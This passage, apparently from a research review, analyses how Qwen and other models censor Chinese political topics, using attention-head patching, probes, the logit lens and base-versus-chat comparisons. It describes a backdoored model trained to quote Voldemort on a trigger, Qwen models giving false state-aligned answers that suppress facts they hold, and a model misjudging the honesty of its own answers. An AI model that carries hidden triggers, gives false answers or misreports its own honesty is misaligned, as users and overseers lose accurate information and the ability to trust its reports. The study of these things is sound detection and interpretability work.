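I'm more worried that the score reflects the change of subject as well as refusal. A reply about the Berlin Wall is an unlikely answer to a question about Tiananmen whether or not the model refuses, and this must account for some of the gap $G$. A head that only passed on the subject of the question could therefore score on both necessity and sufficiency, because swapping it would make a reply about the other event more likely. Frank reports that the head gives most weight to the relevant token in sensitive questions and to punctuation in the controls,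 which fits both a trigger for refusal and a head that passes on the subject. Repeating the swaps on pairs that the model answers freely, such as the Berlin Wall and the Prague Spring, would show how much of the 1.127 percent is due to political sensitivity.

Switching the head off gives evidence more closely tied to refusal, because attribution uses refusal tokens. Frank switched it off on 120 pairs and measured six later heads.

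| Later head | Change in attribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 7 | −0.0280 | −0.0365 to −0.0199 |
| Layer 23, head 2 | −0.0197 | −0.0275 to −0.0124 |
| Layer 22, head 5 | −0.0057 | −0.0096 to −0.0018 |
| Layer 22, head 4 | −0.0039 | −0.0076 to −0.0003 |
| Layer 23, head 3 | −0.0024 | −0.0047 to −0.0002 |
| Layer 22, head 6 | +0.0183 | +0.0130 to +0.0238 |

Five of the six heads contributed 5 to 26 percent less to refusal than normal. The 26 percent drop was in head 5 of layer 22, which normally contributed very little. Head 7 in the same layer dropped by 17 percent, about five times as much in absolute terms. Head 6 contributed more to refusal than normal, which offset almost a third of the other five heads' combined drop.

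Removing almost any head might disturb the ones after it, so Frank also switched off ten random heads at similar depths, using 20 pairs. This weakened the later heads by 3.91 percent on average and 7.66 percent at most, compared with 10.51 percent for the candidate trigger. Switching off an average random head therefore has over a third of the trigger's effect. The remaining difference suggests that the later heads depend on the trigger in particular, though ten heads is a small comparison group.

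### How a head can matter without pushing towards refusal

The candidate trigger and the later heads together contribute under 1 percent of the output attribution. In the earlier toy model, a component can have no attribution and still determine the answer. The factual word there has the list $(0, 1, 1)$ and the official word has $(0, 1, -1)$, so the choice between them depends only on the third number of the hidden state.

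Suppose the state starts as $(0, 2, 1)$, which favours the factual word by 3 to 1. An early head adds 1 to the first number. A later head then multiplies the first number by −2 and adds the result to the third. The state is now $(1, 2, -1)$, which favours the official word by 3 to 1. The early head's attribution is zero because neither word's list uses the first number. But switching off the early head leaves the first number at 0, so the later head adds nothing and the factual word wins.

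Researchers have known about this kind of indirect influence since at least 2020, when *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* found that the attention heads with the largest indirect effects in several GPT-2 models were in the middle layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced a way to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads.

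Switching off the early head in the toy model reverses the answer, but swapping the candidate trigger in Qwen3-8B closes about one percent of the gap. The candidate's measured effect is therefore small, like its attribution. The toy model shows why attribution can miss an influential head, but not how influential the candidate is.

MLPs seem to matter more. They accounted for about 23 percent of the direct attribution on the 120 varied pairs and 61 percent on prompts about a single topic. In a further swapping test, Frank measured the change along a political direction in the hidden states. The change was between 5.2 and 8.7 for the top MLP layers and about 2 for the candidate trigger.

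Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, also found that MLPs dominated. They trained the base version of Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three methods, and then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts. With one of the methods, the strongest head had an effect of +0.19 and the strongest MLP +0.48. This suggests that an explanation based mainly on attention heads leaves out much of how such a model refuses. It doesn't refute the layer-17 result, because their model was trained differently from the one Frank tested and their prompts weren't political.

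Combining results from single swaps is also a problem, because they generally can't show whether a head's effect would stay the same after an earlier head changed (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*). Testing this requires changing the earlier head and measuring the output twice, once with the later head's output replaced and once with it held at its normal value. In a well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62 percent of its typical size. The same test on head 17 and the layer-22 heads would show whether Frank's separate measurements can be combined.

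### Early separation and a later signal

Placing detection at layers 15 and 16 seems to conflict with Frank's earlier results, in which probes classified held-out Tiananmen questions perfectly by layer 3.

Those probes could use whichever boundary worked best at each layer. The later signal is the strength of the hidden state along one specific direction, such as the difference between the average sensitive and control states. Suppose sensitive questions score 0.2 along that direction at layer 3 and controls score −0.2, with little variation within each group. At layer 16, the scores are 8 and 1. A probe separates the groups perfectly at both layers, but the gap between their scores grows from 0.4 to 7.

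The growth could matter a great deal for head 17, because its fixed weights respond only to information in certain forms, while a researcher can fit a new probe to whatever form the information takes. The information can therefore be separable early but not usable by head 17 until much later.

However, raw scores at different layers aren't directly comparable, because hidden states tend to grow as they pass through a model, so Nguyen and colleagues divide by the average size of the states at each layer. In Frank's data, control questions averaged 7.3 along a political direction at layer 17 in a pilot with eight prompts. At layer 35 in the larger set, control questions averaged 110.5 and sensitive questions averaged 142.3. A high raw score doesn't mean a question is sensitive, and the largest scores come long after layers 15 and 16. Those layers matter to Frank's account because they come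 just before head 17 and because changing the hidden states there changes refusals. Frank also found that disguised wording can weaken the early signal.

### From internal scores to written refusals

AI judges counted refusals on only nine of the 120 sensitive questions, including all eight on Tiananmen and one on Falun Gong, the banned spiritual movement. Their other labels add up to 84 factual answers, 17 state-aligned ones, six evasive ones and four on which the judges disagreed. The necessity and sufficiency scores average over all 120 pairs, so they mostly describe questions the model didn't refuse. Reporting the eight Tiananmen pairs separately would make the link to refusal clearer, though eight pairs is a very small sample.

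The count of nine also depends on how strictly one defines refusal. In a separate run on the same 120 questions, a conservative automatic check again found nine refusals, but two people independently marked 22 and 44, each including those nine. Even by the highest count, the model answered most of the questions, but the disagreement shows that people draw the line between refusal and evasion in very different places.

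The best evidence connecting the signal to written refusals in Qwen3-8B comes from changing whole hidden states. As described earlier, weakening the sensitive signal ended the refusals on Tiananmen. Frank also strengthened the signal on control questions by adding up to 50 times the sensitive-minus-control difference at the detection layer. At the highest strength, the model refused six of the eight questions paired with Xinjiang but none of those paired with Hong Kong or Falun Gong. These results support a connection between the signal and refusal that varies by topic, but they don't show that it runs through head 17, because every later component receives the altered state.

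Frank tested more directly how attention heads affect written answers, using harmful requests to Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Human raters labelled 33 answers for each condition without knowing which heads he had altered.

| Heads altered | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The candidate trigger in layer 13 | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
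| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Removing the influence of one head hardly changed the refusals, but removing the influence of ten heads across several layers changed them greatly. The number of heads can't be the whole explanation, since removing the influence of seven heads in a single layer also did little. The raters recorded only whether each answer was a refusal, so some of the answers that weren't refusals may have been useless or incoherent.

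The single head may still matter despite the 32 refusals, because Phi-4-mini could refuse by another route when the candidate trigger fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer, another can compensate, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation for many individual heads. If Phi-4-mini does have another route, the head doesn't control refusal by itself.

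The internal scores also predicted individual answers poorly. Across 96 of the altered model's answers, the change in the internal signal had a correlation of 0.43 with refusal, but this came from differences between the interventions. Once Frank accounted for those, the correlation was −0.09, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.22. This estimate is imprecise because in most conditions nearly all the answers had the same label.

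The mismatch was larger in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Switching off its candidate trigger weakened some later heads, as in Qwen3-8B. But when Frank altered whole bands of heads and had the model write answers, refusals fell only from 30 to 29 out of 30, by an automatic count.

Frank's account also applies only to refusal, because his attributions compare refusal tokens with the start of an ordinary reply. In a small screen of 24 prompts, the highest attribution of any head fell from 0.38 in Qwen3-8B to between 0.05 and 0.15 in the two Qwen3.5 models, which give state-aligned answers instead of refusing. We would expect a fall like this in models that have stopped refusing, however they produce the official account. Tracing how they produce it would require comparing the tokens that begin a state-aligned answer with those that begin a factual answer to the same question.

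## Base and chat versions compared in Qwen3.5-9B

A chat model starts out as a copy of its base model, so comparing the two on the same questions shows what chat training changed. If probes detect the topic in the chat model but not in the base model, chat training must have added it. If they detect it in both models and only the chat model gives the official account, chat training changed the response.

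*What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, a May 2026 study by the pseudonymous author s314, compares the base and chat versions of Qwen3.5-9B. The model refused none of Frank's Chinese questions but got the most state-aligned rating possible. The study used 200 prompts in four classes, including questions on neutral politics and on subjects that are sensitive in China. It looks at three directions in the hidden states, one each for sensitive topics, refusal and the style of censorship. The third is useful because a model can censor in several ways, including denial and propaganda, which s314 describes as different trained templates.

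This is one person's work on one model. s314 used AI to write the post from the raw results, and told readers on the forum Hacker News that its content was consistent with the experimental outputs. That assurance is some protection against invented numbers, but the experiment could still be badly designed.

### The topic signal before and after chat training

Probes separated sensitive questions from neutral politics with about 95 percent accuracy in both the base model and the chat model, even though the two answer differently. The topic information therefore comes from learning to predict text, not from chat training. We would expect this, because articles about Tiananmen and articles about a Norwegian election use different words and appear in different places.

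If the four classes are equal in size, the comparison uses 100 questions, and 95 percent accuracy means five errors. With so few questions, a difference of a few points between the two models could easily go unnoticed.

Chat training could have changed the signal even though probes are equally accurate on both versions. The signal could have grown much stronger, or moved to a different direction, without changing the accuracy of a newly fitted probe, as with the early and late layers of Qwen3-8B.

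Fitting a probe on the base model and applying it unchanged to the chat model would test this. It would be a fairer test than Frank's attempt to apply a direction from Qwen3-8B to GLM-4, because a chat model starts from its base model's weights and the two probably still use similar coordinates. High accuracy would show that the direction still worked after chat training, and the size of the scores would show whether the signal had grown.

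### Why the probe confuses Kosovo with Taiwan

The topic probe wrongly grouped questions about Kosovo and Catalonia with the sensitive Chinese subjects. These errors are more informative than the 95 percent figure because Frank's probes might have detected only whether a question was about China, and a probe like that would not have made them.

Both places, like Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, are subject to disputes over whether a territory should govern itself, and questions about all of them use the same vocabulary of independence, sovereignty and referendums. If many of the sensitive questions used to fit the probe concern such disputes, giving weight to that vocabulary helps the probe label them correctly, but the probe will then also flag questions about separatism in Europe.

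The model could also have learned from its training text that Kosovo is a delicate subject for Beijing. China doesn't recognise Kosovo as a state and has an obvious interest in how people talk about secession anywhere, so the probe's "error" would then be partly correct. Asking about Kosovo's currency or its football team would help to distinguish these explanations. A probe that responds to disputes over independence should not flag those questions, while one that responds to the name should.

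These two places show that the probe can reach 95 percent by detecting something that overlaps with "politically sensitive in China", which is the researcher's name for the label. Two places are too few to establish what the probe detects.

### Late layers that are easy to read and hard to change

s314 also fitted probes for the response class, meaning the kind of answer the model goes on to give. In the late layers, the state after each block (one layer's attention heads and MLP) predicted the response class with 97 to 100 percent accuracy. Yet removing single components there did nothing to the answers.

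These two results are compatible because each block adds to the hidden state, so information added by one block stays there unless a later block cancels it. Once the hidden state contains information about the kind of answer the model will give, that information is available at every later block. Scores of 99 percent at ten late blocks may therefore be a single finding.

The same structure can protect the answer from small changes. Suppose five late components each add 1 to a number $r$ when the model is heading for the official account, and subtract 1 when it is heading for a factual one. The model gives the official account if the total is positive:

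$$r = r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4 + r_5$$

After the first component, $r$ is 1 or −1, and after the fifth it is 5 or −5. A probe separates the two cases perfectly at all five points. Removing any one component leaves 4 or −4, and removing any four leaves 1 or −1, so neither removal changes the answer. This is called redundant encoding because several components carry the same information, and the model can do without most of them.

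A null result from removing one component at a time could therefore mean either that the components are redundant or that none of them influences the decision, which comes from somewhere else. To tell these apart, a researcher has to remove components in groups, as Frank did with attention heads in Phi-4-mini.

s314 also replaced parts of the hidden state. Replacing three coordinates, one for each of the directions, changed 7 percent of the answers. Replacing the whole state changed 31 percent.

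The three coordinates achieved less than a quarter of the effect. The two figures should have been about the same if the three directions contained everything that determined the response. Most of what determines the response at that point in the model therefore lies outside these directions, even though all three have excellent probe accuracy.

Even replacing the whole hidden state changed only 31 percent of the answers. One likely reason is that a hidden state belongs to one token at one layer, so attention heads in later layers can still collect the original information from the other tokens in the question. If so, the information is redundant across tokens as well as across components.

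Both percentages need a baseline. Replacing three random coordinates would show how many answers change when the intervention has nothing to do with censorship. If 5 percent changed, the 7 percent would mean very little. A whole hidden state also contains the question's subject, tone and language, so some of the 31 percent may have changed for reasons other than censorship. A switch from refusing to denying would count as a change too.

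### Equal movement, unequal answers

After one of the interventions, s314 measured how far the hidden states had moved along a probe direction. They had moved by the same amount for all topics, but answers about Hong Kong changed far more often than answers about Taiwan.

Someone who had looked only at the probe would have concluded that the intervention worked equally well on both subjects. To see how this can go wrong, let $m_q$ be the lead that the official account has over the factual one on question $q$ before the intervention. If the intervention moves the state a distance $\delta$ along the direction, the new lead is roughly

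$$m_q' = m_q - k_q\,\delta$$

where $k_q$ measures how strongly the answer to that question depends on the direction. The answer changes only if $m_q'$ falls below zero.

The same $\delta$ can produce different results in two ways. First, Taiwan may start further from the boundary. Suppose $k_q\,\delta$ is 2 for both topics, and the official account leads by 1 on Hong Kong and by 5 on Taiwan. The intervention reduces the Hong Kong lead to −1, which changes the answer, but the Taiwan lead only falls to 3, so that answer stays the same. This seems plausible because official texts state the claim that Taiwan belongs to China briefly and in nearly identical words, while accounts of the Hong Kong protests vary more.

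The second possibility is that $k_q$ differs. The model might compute its answers about Taiwan in a way that hardly uses this direction, so moving the state any distance along it would have no effect.

Measuring the probabilities of the two accounts before and after the intervention would distinguish these explanations. If the more probable account's lead shrinks by the same amount on both topics, that lead was larger on Taiwan to begin with. If the lead on Taiwan doesn't change, the direction is irrelevant there. Counting changed answers wouldn't distinguish the explanations, and neither would measuring movement along the probe direction, because the intervention sets that movement.

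Frank found similarly uneven effects across topics when he strengthened the sensitive signal in Qwen3-8B. Both results are hard to reconcile with a single switch that controls censorship on every topic.

### Chinese words in the middle layers

A probe requires labels. The logit lens is a way of reading hidden states without any. Normally a model multiplies only the final hidden state by each token's output list $u_t$ to get that token's score. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the state $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

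$$z_t^{(\ell)} = h_\ell\cdot u_t$$

The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the model would be most likely to output if processing stopped at that layer. Reading them layer by layer gives what looks like a record of how the answer forms.

The lens showed Chinese tokens in the middle layers of Qwen3.5-9B, but s314 found that these tokens did not drive the answer. This is evidence against the explanation that the model censors by translating the question into Chinese internally, arriving at the account that dominates Chinese text, and translating that account back.

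The toy model from the previous section shows how the logit lens can mislead. Its hidden state began as $(0, 2, 1)$, which gives the factual word a score of 3 and the official word a score of 1. A logit lens at that point would give the factual word an 88 percent chance. Later components changed the state to $(1, 2, -1)$, and the model wrote the official word. The lens reading was calculated correctly but did not match the model's final answer.

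Middle-layer states are especially likely to cause this problem, because they feed into later layers and don't have to be in the form that the output calculation expects. A Chinese token can score highly because its list of numbers happens to line up with something that later layers use for another purpose. The token may also stand for a concept rather than a word the model is about to write. Qwen models learn from a lot of Chinese text, so a middle-layer state for "government" might well resemble the list of numbers for the Chinese word.

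A simple check is to run the lens on questions about cooking or football. If Chinese tokens appear there just as often, they have to do with how the model was built, not politics. Even appearing only on political questions would be a correlation, like a probe's accuracy.

### Finding what chat training changed without choosing a topic

All of these methods start from a researcher's suspicion that a model censors Chinese politics. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for unusual behaviour without specifying it in advance.

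They start with two models, a suspect $s$ and a reference $r$. They train the reference to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Training minimises the squared distance between the two models' states, added up over layers:

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert h_\ell^{r}(x) - h_\ell^{s}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

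The reference model is trained to imitate how the suspect model processes everyday requests, with few or no examples on rare subjects. If the suspect processes a rare subject in a special way, the reference won't have learned to do the same, and the two models' hidden states will differ more than usual. Haselhorst and colleagues measure this difference at the last token of each new prompt, before the model has written anything, using both the plain distance and the cosine.

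The researchers first tested the method on models with backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. One was a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Questions that merely mentioned Harry Potter didn't trigger the quotes, but they still produced a large difference between the two models. The method can therefore find the topic around a behaviour but not exactly which prompts trigger it, so a high score for a topic doesn't mean that the model behaves oddly on every question about it.

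In the censorship experiment, the suspect was the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, and the reference was its base model after training on WildChat. The experiment therefore compares base and chat models, as s314's study does. The WildChat training gives the base model the general effects of chat training, such as answering questions instead of continuing them. Any remaining difference comes from effects that don't show up in everyday conversations.

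Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts covering many subjects. They report that the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first, at 4.4 standard deviations above the average by plain distance and 3.6 by cosine. When they ran the same procedure on the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, that group scored below the average for ordinary prompts. Chat training therefore doesn't always produce the difference found in Qwen2.5.

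The main censorship group may not have ranked first. The main results score each ranking on how well it puts relevant groups near the top. The score divides each group's relevance, which an AI model rated from 0 to 10, by $\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, adds up the results and compares the total with that of the ideal ranking. Only two of the 518 groups count as relevant to censorship. If the more relevant one came first, the score for the top ten would be at least 0.61, but the reported scores are 0.49 for plain distance and 0.26 for cosine. Relevance ratings of 9 and 4 reproduce both figures to four decimal places if the main group came second by plain distance and seventh by cosine. The appendix may describe a different run.

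This doesn't undo the finding, since a group chosen in advance would rank seventh or better by luck only about once in 74 tries. But it does make the signal weaker than "first of 518" suggests, and Haselhorst and colleagues call it modest. Prompts containing the backdoors' triggers reached 7 to 205 standard deviations by cosine, compared with 5 for censorship in Qwen2.5.

The results for an early 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model are weaker still. The paper places the Chinese group in the top 5 percent, but the group was only 1.76 standard deviations above average by plain distance and 0.85 by cosine. The whole ranking scored about one standard deviation better than a random shuffle, which is very little evidence.

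For Qwen2.5, Haselhorst and colleagues also scored "near-miss" prompts, which are close to the sensitive topics but not part of them. These scored slightly below the average for ordinary prompts. If they include everyday questions about China, this would suggest that the method detects sensitivity rather than China in general, and would be better evidence than Frank's held-out topics that chat training affected the two differently.

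The Llama 2 control is useful but narrow. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on English text and had no particular reason to train it specially on Chinese politics, so a low score is unsurprising. A recent chat model developed outside China but trained on plenty of Chinese text would be a harder test. Parts of the paper's appendix state that the result gives "high confidence" that someone installed the behaviour deliberately. The limitations section correctly withdraws this claim, because a difference in hidden states shows that chat training had an unusual effect on these prompts but can't show why the developers trained the model as they did, or whether the effect made the answers less accurate.

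### Did the model learn the official account from its training text?

The results so far are consistent with the idea that the base model learned the facts and chat training taught the model to withhold them. The main alternative explanation is that the model isn't suppressing anything, and repeats the official account because its training text made that account the most likely output.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, tested this idea on seven models from American companies, which Chinese law doesn't require to censor. They asked each question in Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, which are usual in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording was identical, so translation couldn't explain differences in the answers. When asked in Simplified characters to describe the Uyghurs, ChatGPT wrote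 about festivals, handicrafts and "some tense relations" with Han Chinese, but in Traditional characters it wrote about camps, surveillance and genocide.

The researchers also trained a classifier that could tell, with 91 percent accuracy, whether text had passed through Chinese censorship. It labelled significantly more of the Simplified answers as censored for GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models. A likely source is Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Ahmed and colleagues searched it for 326 sites that follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found material from 325 of them.

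Anthropic's two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with almost no Simplified answers labelled as censored but a substantial share of Traditional ones. For Llama 3.2, the difference between scripts was also significant on the control prompts, so it may have little to do with sensitive subjects. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause without knowing the models' training data, and that the people who use the two scripts differ in more than their exposure to censorship.

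Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed the training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose original training data contained little Chinese, on Chinese documents. They trained one version on news articles that the government had scripted, another on unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. All of them then went through the same ordinary chat training in English.

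After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if training had no effect. Training on unscripted state news or web pages also moved the answers in this direction, but less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes, the one trained on unscripted state news called it a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no and cited "people's democracy".

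The experiment shows that training on enough official text is sufficient to make this model produce state-aligned framing, even though no one taught it to censor. Real training data also contains nontrivial amounts of such text. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set, to state-scripted or state-curated news, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Commercial models show the expected pattern too. On their companion site, Waight and colleagues report that human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75.3 percent of comparisons.

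So a model that follows the official line in Chinese isn't necessarily suppressing what it knows. But training text doesn't explain the differences between developers well. American and Chinese companies use much of the same public Chinese text, and Pan and Xu found that a model's developer affected its answers more than the language of the question did. Training text also doesn't explain refusals well. A model can learn the government's account of events from newspapers, but they don't teach it to say that it can't discuss those events. Models most likely learn to refuse from chat training, or from text that other chat models wrote.

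### What the base model's answers add

The base model should provide the best evidence of what the model learned from raw text, since it was trained on all of that text and had no chat training. According to s314, Qwen3.5-9B-Base gives accurate, Western-framed answers on every Chinese topic in the study when prompted to continue a piece of text. The topics include Tiananmen, the man who stood in front of the tanks, and allegations of organ harvesting from Falun Gong members.

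If this is right, the model learned more than the official account from the raw text, and something in the later training stopped the rest from appearing in its answers. For Qwen3.5-9B, this is the most direct argument against the learned-belief explanation.

Its first weak point is that a model can learn a factual account from English text and an official one from Chinese text, and produce whichever matches the prompt's language. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that, like Qwen3.5-9B, gives state-aligned answers in Chinese.

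| Explanation | Base model, English | Base model, Chinese | Chat model, English | Chat model, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned the official account from Chinese text | Factual | Official | Factual | Official |
| Chat training taught it to give the official account | Factual | Factual | Official or factual | Official |

Accurate English text from the base model is consistent with both rows. The rows differ in the second column, so the decisive test is how often the base model completes Chinese text with the facts. Both causes may also have contributed, with Chinese text making the official account fairly likely and chat training making it nearly certain.

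The opening of the text also affects a base model's answer, because the model continues in the same style. An opening that reads like a Western encyclopedia makes a Western account more likely, and one that reads like the *People's Daily* makes the Chinese government's account more likely. Both continuations may be good predictions, so an accurate one shows that the model has the information available, but not that it treats this account as the true one. Western framing is also not the same as accuracy, so a fair test would score specific facts, such as dates and names, that don't depend on the framing.

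Sanchez's margins for Qwen3-8B-Base look less favourable, which is a reason not to extend s314's result to every Qwen base model without testing.

A fact present in the base model may be missing from the chat model, because chat training changes the weights and could in principle replace the fact instead of teaching the model to withhold it. Showing suppression in the chat model therefore requires signs that the fact is still there, such as the correct details that occasionally turned up among Qwen3-32B's false answers about Uyghurs, or GLM-Z1's full answers in English to questions it refused in Chinese. Researchers could test Qwen3.5-9B the same way by asking the chat model each question many times in both languages and checking whether it ever produces the details that its base model gave.

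## Detecting false answers in Qwen3: probes compared with asking the model

Casademunt and colleagues repeatedly questioned two chat models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, which also processes images, to test what the models know. The researchers then compared ways of detecting the false answers, including a linear probe meant to detect falsehoods rather than topics.

The questions cover 12 subjects, such as Falun Gong, Liu Xiaobo and the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to mass famine around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each subject, and Qwen3-32B answered all 960 five times. Casademunt and colleagues kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, 90 for testing and ten for choosing settings. They scored a refusal at 50 out of 100 and a false answer close to 0, so the selection favours questions the model answers falsely over questions it refuses.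 Because the error rates come from this worst tenth, they don't apply to sensitive questions in general.

To produce the reference facts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 20 times, GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked the claims. This produced more than 1,500 facts. The facts for a question about Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008 include that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired the manifesto. Gemini then recorded whether each Qwen answer mentioned, contradicted or omitted each fact, and gave the whole answer an honesty score from 0 to 100.

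### Evidence that the models kept the facts

A single answer from Qwen3-32B mentioned 44.9 percent of the facts on average, while ten answers to the same question together mentioned 68.8 percent. So the model has stored many more of the facts than it usually includes in one answer, unless the additional ones were guesses.

Over ten answers, Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned only 26.5 percent of the facts, contradicted 43.8 percent, and left out the rest. On these figures alone, the smaller model might not have learned most of them.

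Casademunt and colleagues then trained the model on thousands of conversations in which a user asks whether the assistant's last reply was honest, and the assistant gives an honest verdict. None of these conversations concerned the censored subjects. After training, the model mentioned 73.2 percent of the facts over ten answers and contradicted 20.2 percent. This training couldn't have taught the model what happened to Liu Xiaobo, so the model must already have contained the information it now gave. The facts couldn't have come from a Western model either, because Qwen3-32B wrote the honest verdicts. Contradictions fell by more than half, whereas they should have risen along with correct facts if the training had only made the model say more about subjects on which it had no information.

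Methods that did not change the weights also worked on larger models. Two of them raised the share of facts that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned across ten answers from 26.1 percent to 86.7 and 92.0 percent.

Scoring answers against reference facts has a weakness, because a model can guess some of the facts. For example, one reference fact about a violent police operation in a Hong Kong metro station in 2019 is that videos of it circulated widely on social media, which anyone could infer. One published Qwen3-32B answer about how the authorities treated Liu Xiaobo's family calls his wife Zhang Lili and his award a posthumous Nobel Prize for Literature. (She is Liu Xia, and he won the Peace Prize while in prison.) Gemini still counted one contradiction and 11 reference facts in this answer, the latter presumably because it described harassment, surveillance and travel restrictions. The answer's honesty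 score was 15.

A model that switches from the official account to a critical one can therefore get more facts right by guessing from what usually happens to dissidents' families. Some of the rise from 26.5 to 73.2 percent may come from such guesses. Counting only names, dates and other details that nobody could infer from the question would give a more reliable estimate of how much information the model had kept.

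The content of the honesty training may not matter much either. Training on Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset with no focus on honesty, also made the answers more truthful. The benefit disappeared when the training used Alpaca replies rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.2. Perhaps any further training reduces the censorship somewhat, or the original Alpaca replies shift a model towards a less Chinese outlook. Neither explanation affects the argument about knowledge, since Alpaca isn't a source of facts about these subjects.

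The rise in recovered facts is good evidence of suppression, but it doesn't show that the false answers are lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false while making it, and notes that a model can show a belief in one context without holding it in another. Qwen3 might give the official account automatically, without its hidden states representing the account as false at that moment. A probe for falsehood would then have nothing to detect, even though the facts are still in the weights.

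### A probe trained on identical sentences

The training data for the probe are 306 pairs of short exchanges. In both halves of a pair the assistant makes the same statement, for example that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. In one half the user has told it to give accurate information, and in the other half inaccurate information. The probe reads the hidden states of the statement, so it can't use differences in wording. It is a logistic classifier, which turns the usual weighted sum into a probability:

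$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The statement about the whale is true in both halves of the pair, so a probe can fit such pairs perfectly without separating true statements from false ones. It learns how the hidden state changes when the model is told to mislead. Applying it to censored answers assumes that a falsehood learned in training changes the hidden state in a similar way, even though the user hasn't told the model to mislead.

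Casademunt and colleagues set the probe's threshold so that it falsely flagged 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary Alpaca exchanges. They then applied the probe to the two Qwen models' answers to the test questions.

An answer counted as truthful if its honesty score was above 50, it mentioned more than half of the reference facts and it contradicted none. It counted as untruthful if its score was 50 or lower and it mentioned half of the facts or fewer. All other answers were ambiguous, and the main comparison leaves them out. The results use balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

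$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of untruthful answers flagged} + \text{share of truthful answers passed}\right)$$

Guessing gives 50 percent, however many answers of each kind there are.

### The model's verdict on its own answers

Another way to detect false answers is to ask Qwen3 about them. In one version, Qwen3 is shown the question and answer as another model's work and asked whether the answer is accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the other, the user follows up by asking whether the answer contained anything inaccurate or biased. For comparison, GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't trained to follow Chinese censorship rules, judged the same answers.

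| Method | Qwen3-32B: untruthful / truthful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy | Qwen3-VL-8B: untruthful / truthful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 89.8% / 6.1% | 91.8% | 99.1% / 6.5% | 96.3% |
| Own answer, presented as another model's | 80.9% / 8.3% | 86.3% | 95.5% / 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Own answer, asked directly | 77.6% / 27.0% | 75.3% | 20.5% / 51.6% | 34.4% |
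| Linear probe | 85.7% / 43.0% | 71.3% | 68.7% / 3.2% | 82.7% |

On Qwen3-32B, asking the model about an answer presented as another model's clearly works better than using the probe. The probe catches 4.8 percentage points more of the untruthful answers, but it wrongly flags 34.7 points more of the truthful ones.

On Qwen3-VL-8B the two methods are level in balanced accuracy. The model's own verdict flags too many truthful answers and the probe misses too many false ones, so a different threshold might improve either. There also seem to be very few truthful answers. The percentages fit a total of 31, in which case the probe flagged one of them and the model's verdict flagged nine. Comparing AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, would show whether one method ranks the answers better.

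When asked directly about its own answers, Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than chance. It reported problems in about half of its truthful answers and only a fifth of its untruthful ones. But it flagged 95.5 percent of the untruthful answers when the prompt attributed them to another model. A model's reports about its own honesty can therefore be badly misleading even when it can assess the same text well.

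An accurate verdict doesn't prove that the model knows the facts, because official language is easy to recognise. In one typical false answer about Tibet, the government "always" protects religious freedom "in accordance with the law". A judge told to look for bias and evasion could reject this answer without knowing anything about Tibet. Critical answers with invented details, such as the one about Zhang Lili, would be a better test.

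Casademunt and colleagues recommend the probe mainly because it takes less computation. It needs only a weighted sum over hidden states that the model has already computed, while asking the model for a verdict can require it to write a long response.

### What the probe responds to

In the table, the probe flags 43.0 percent of Qwen3-32B's truthful answers on censored subjects, though its threshold was set to flag only 1 percent of ordinary chat. Something about these answers raises the score, perhaps their political content or cautious tone. To that extent, the probe is again detecting the topic rather than false answers.

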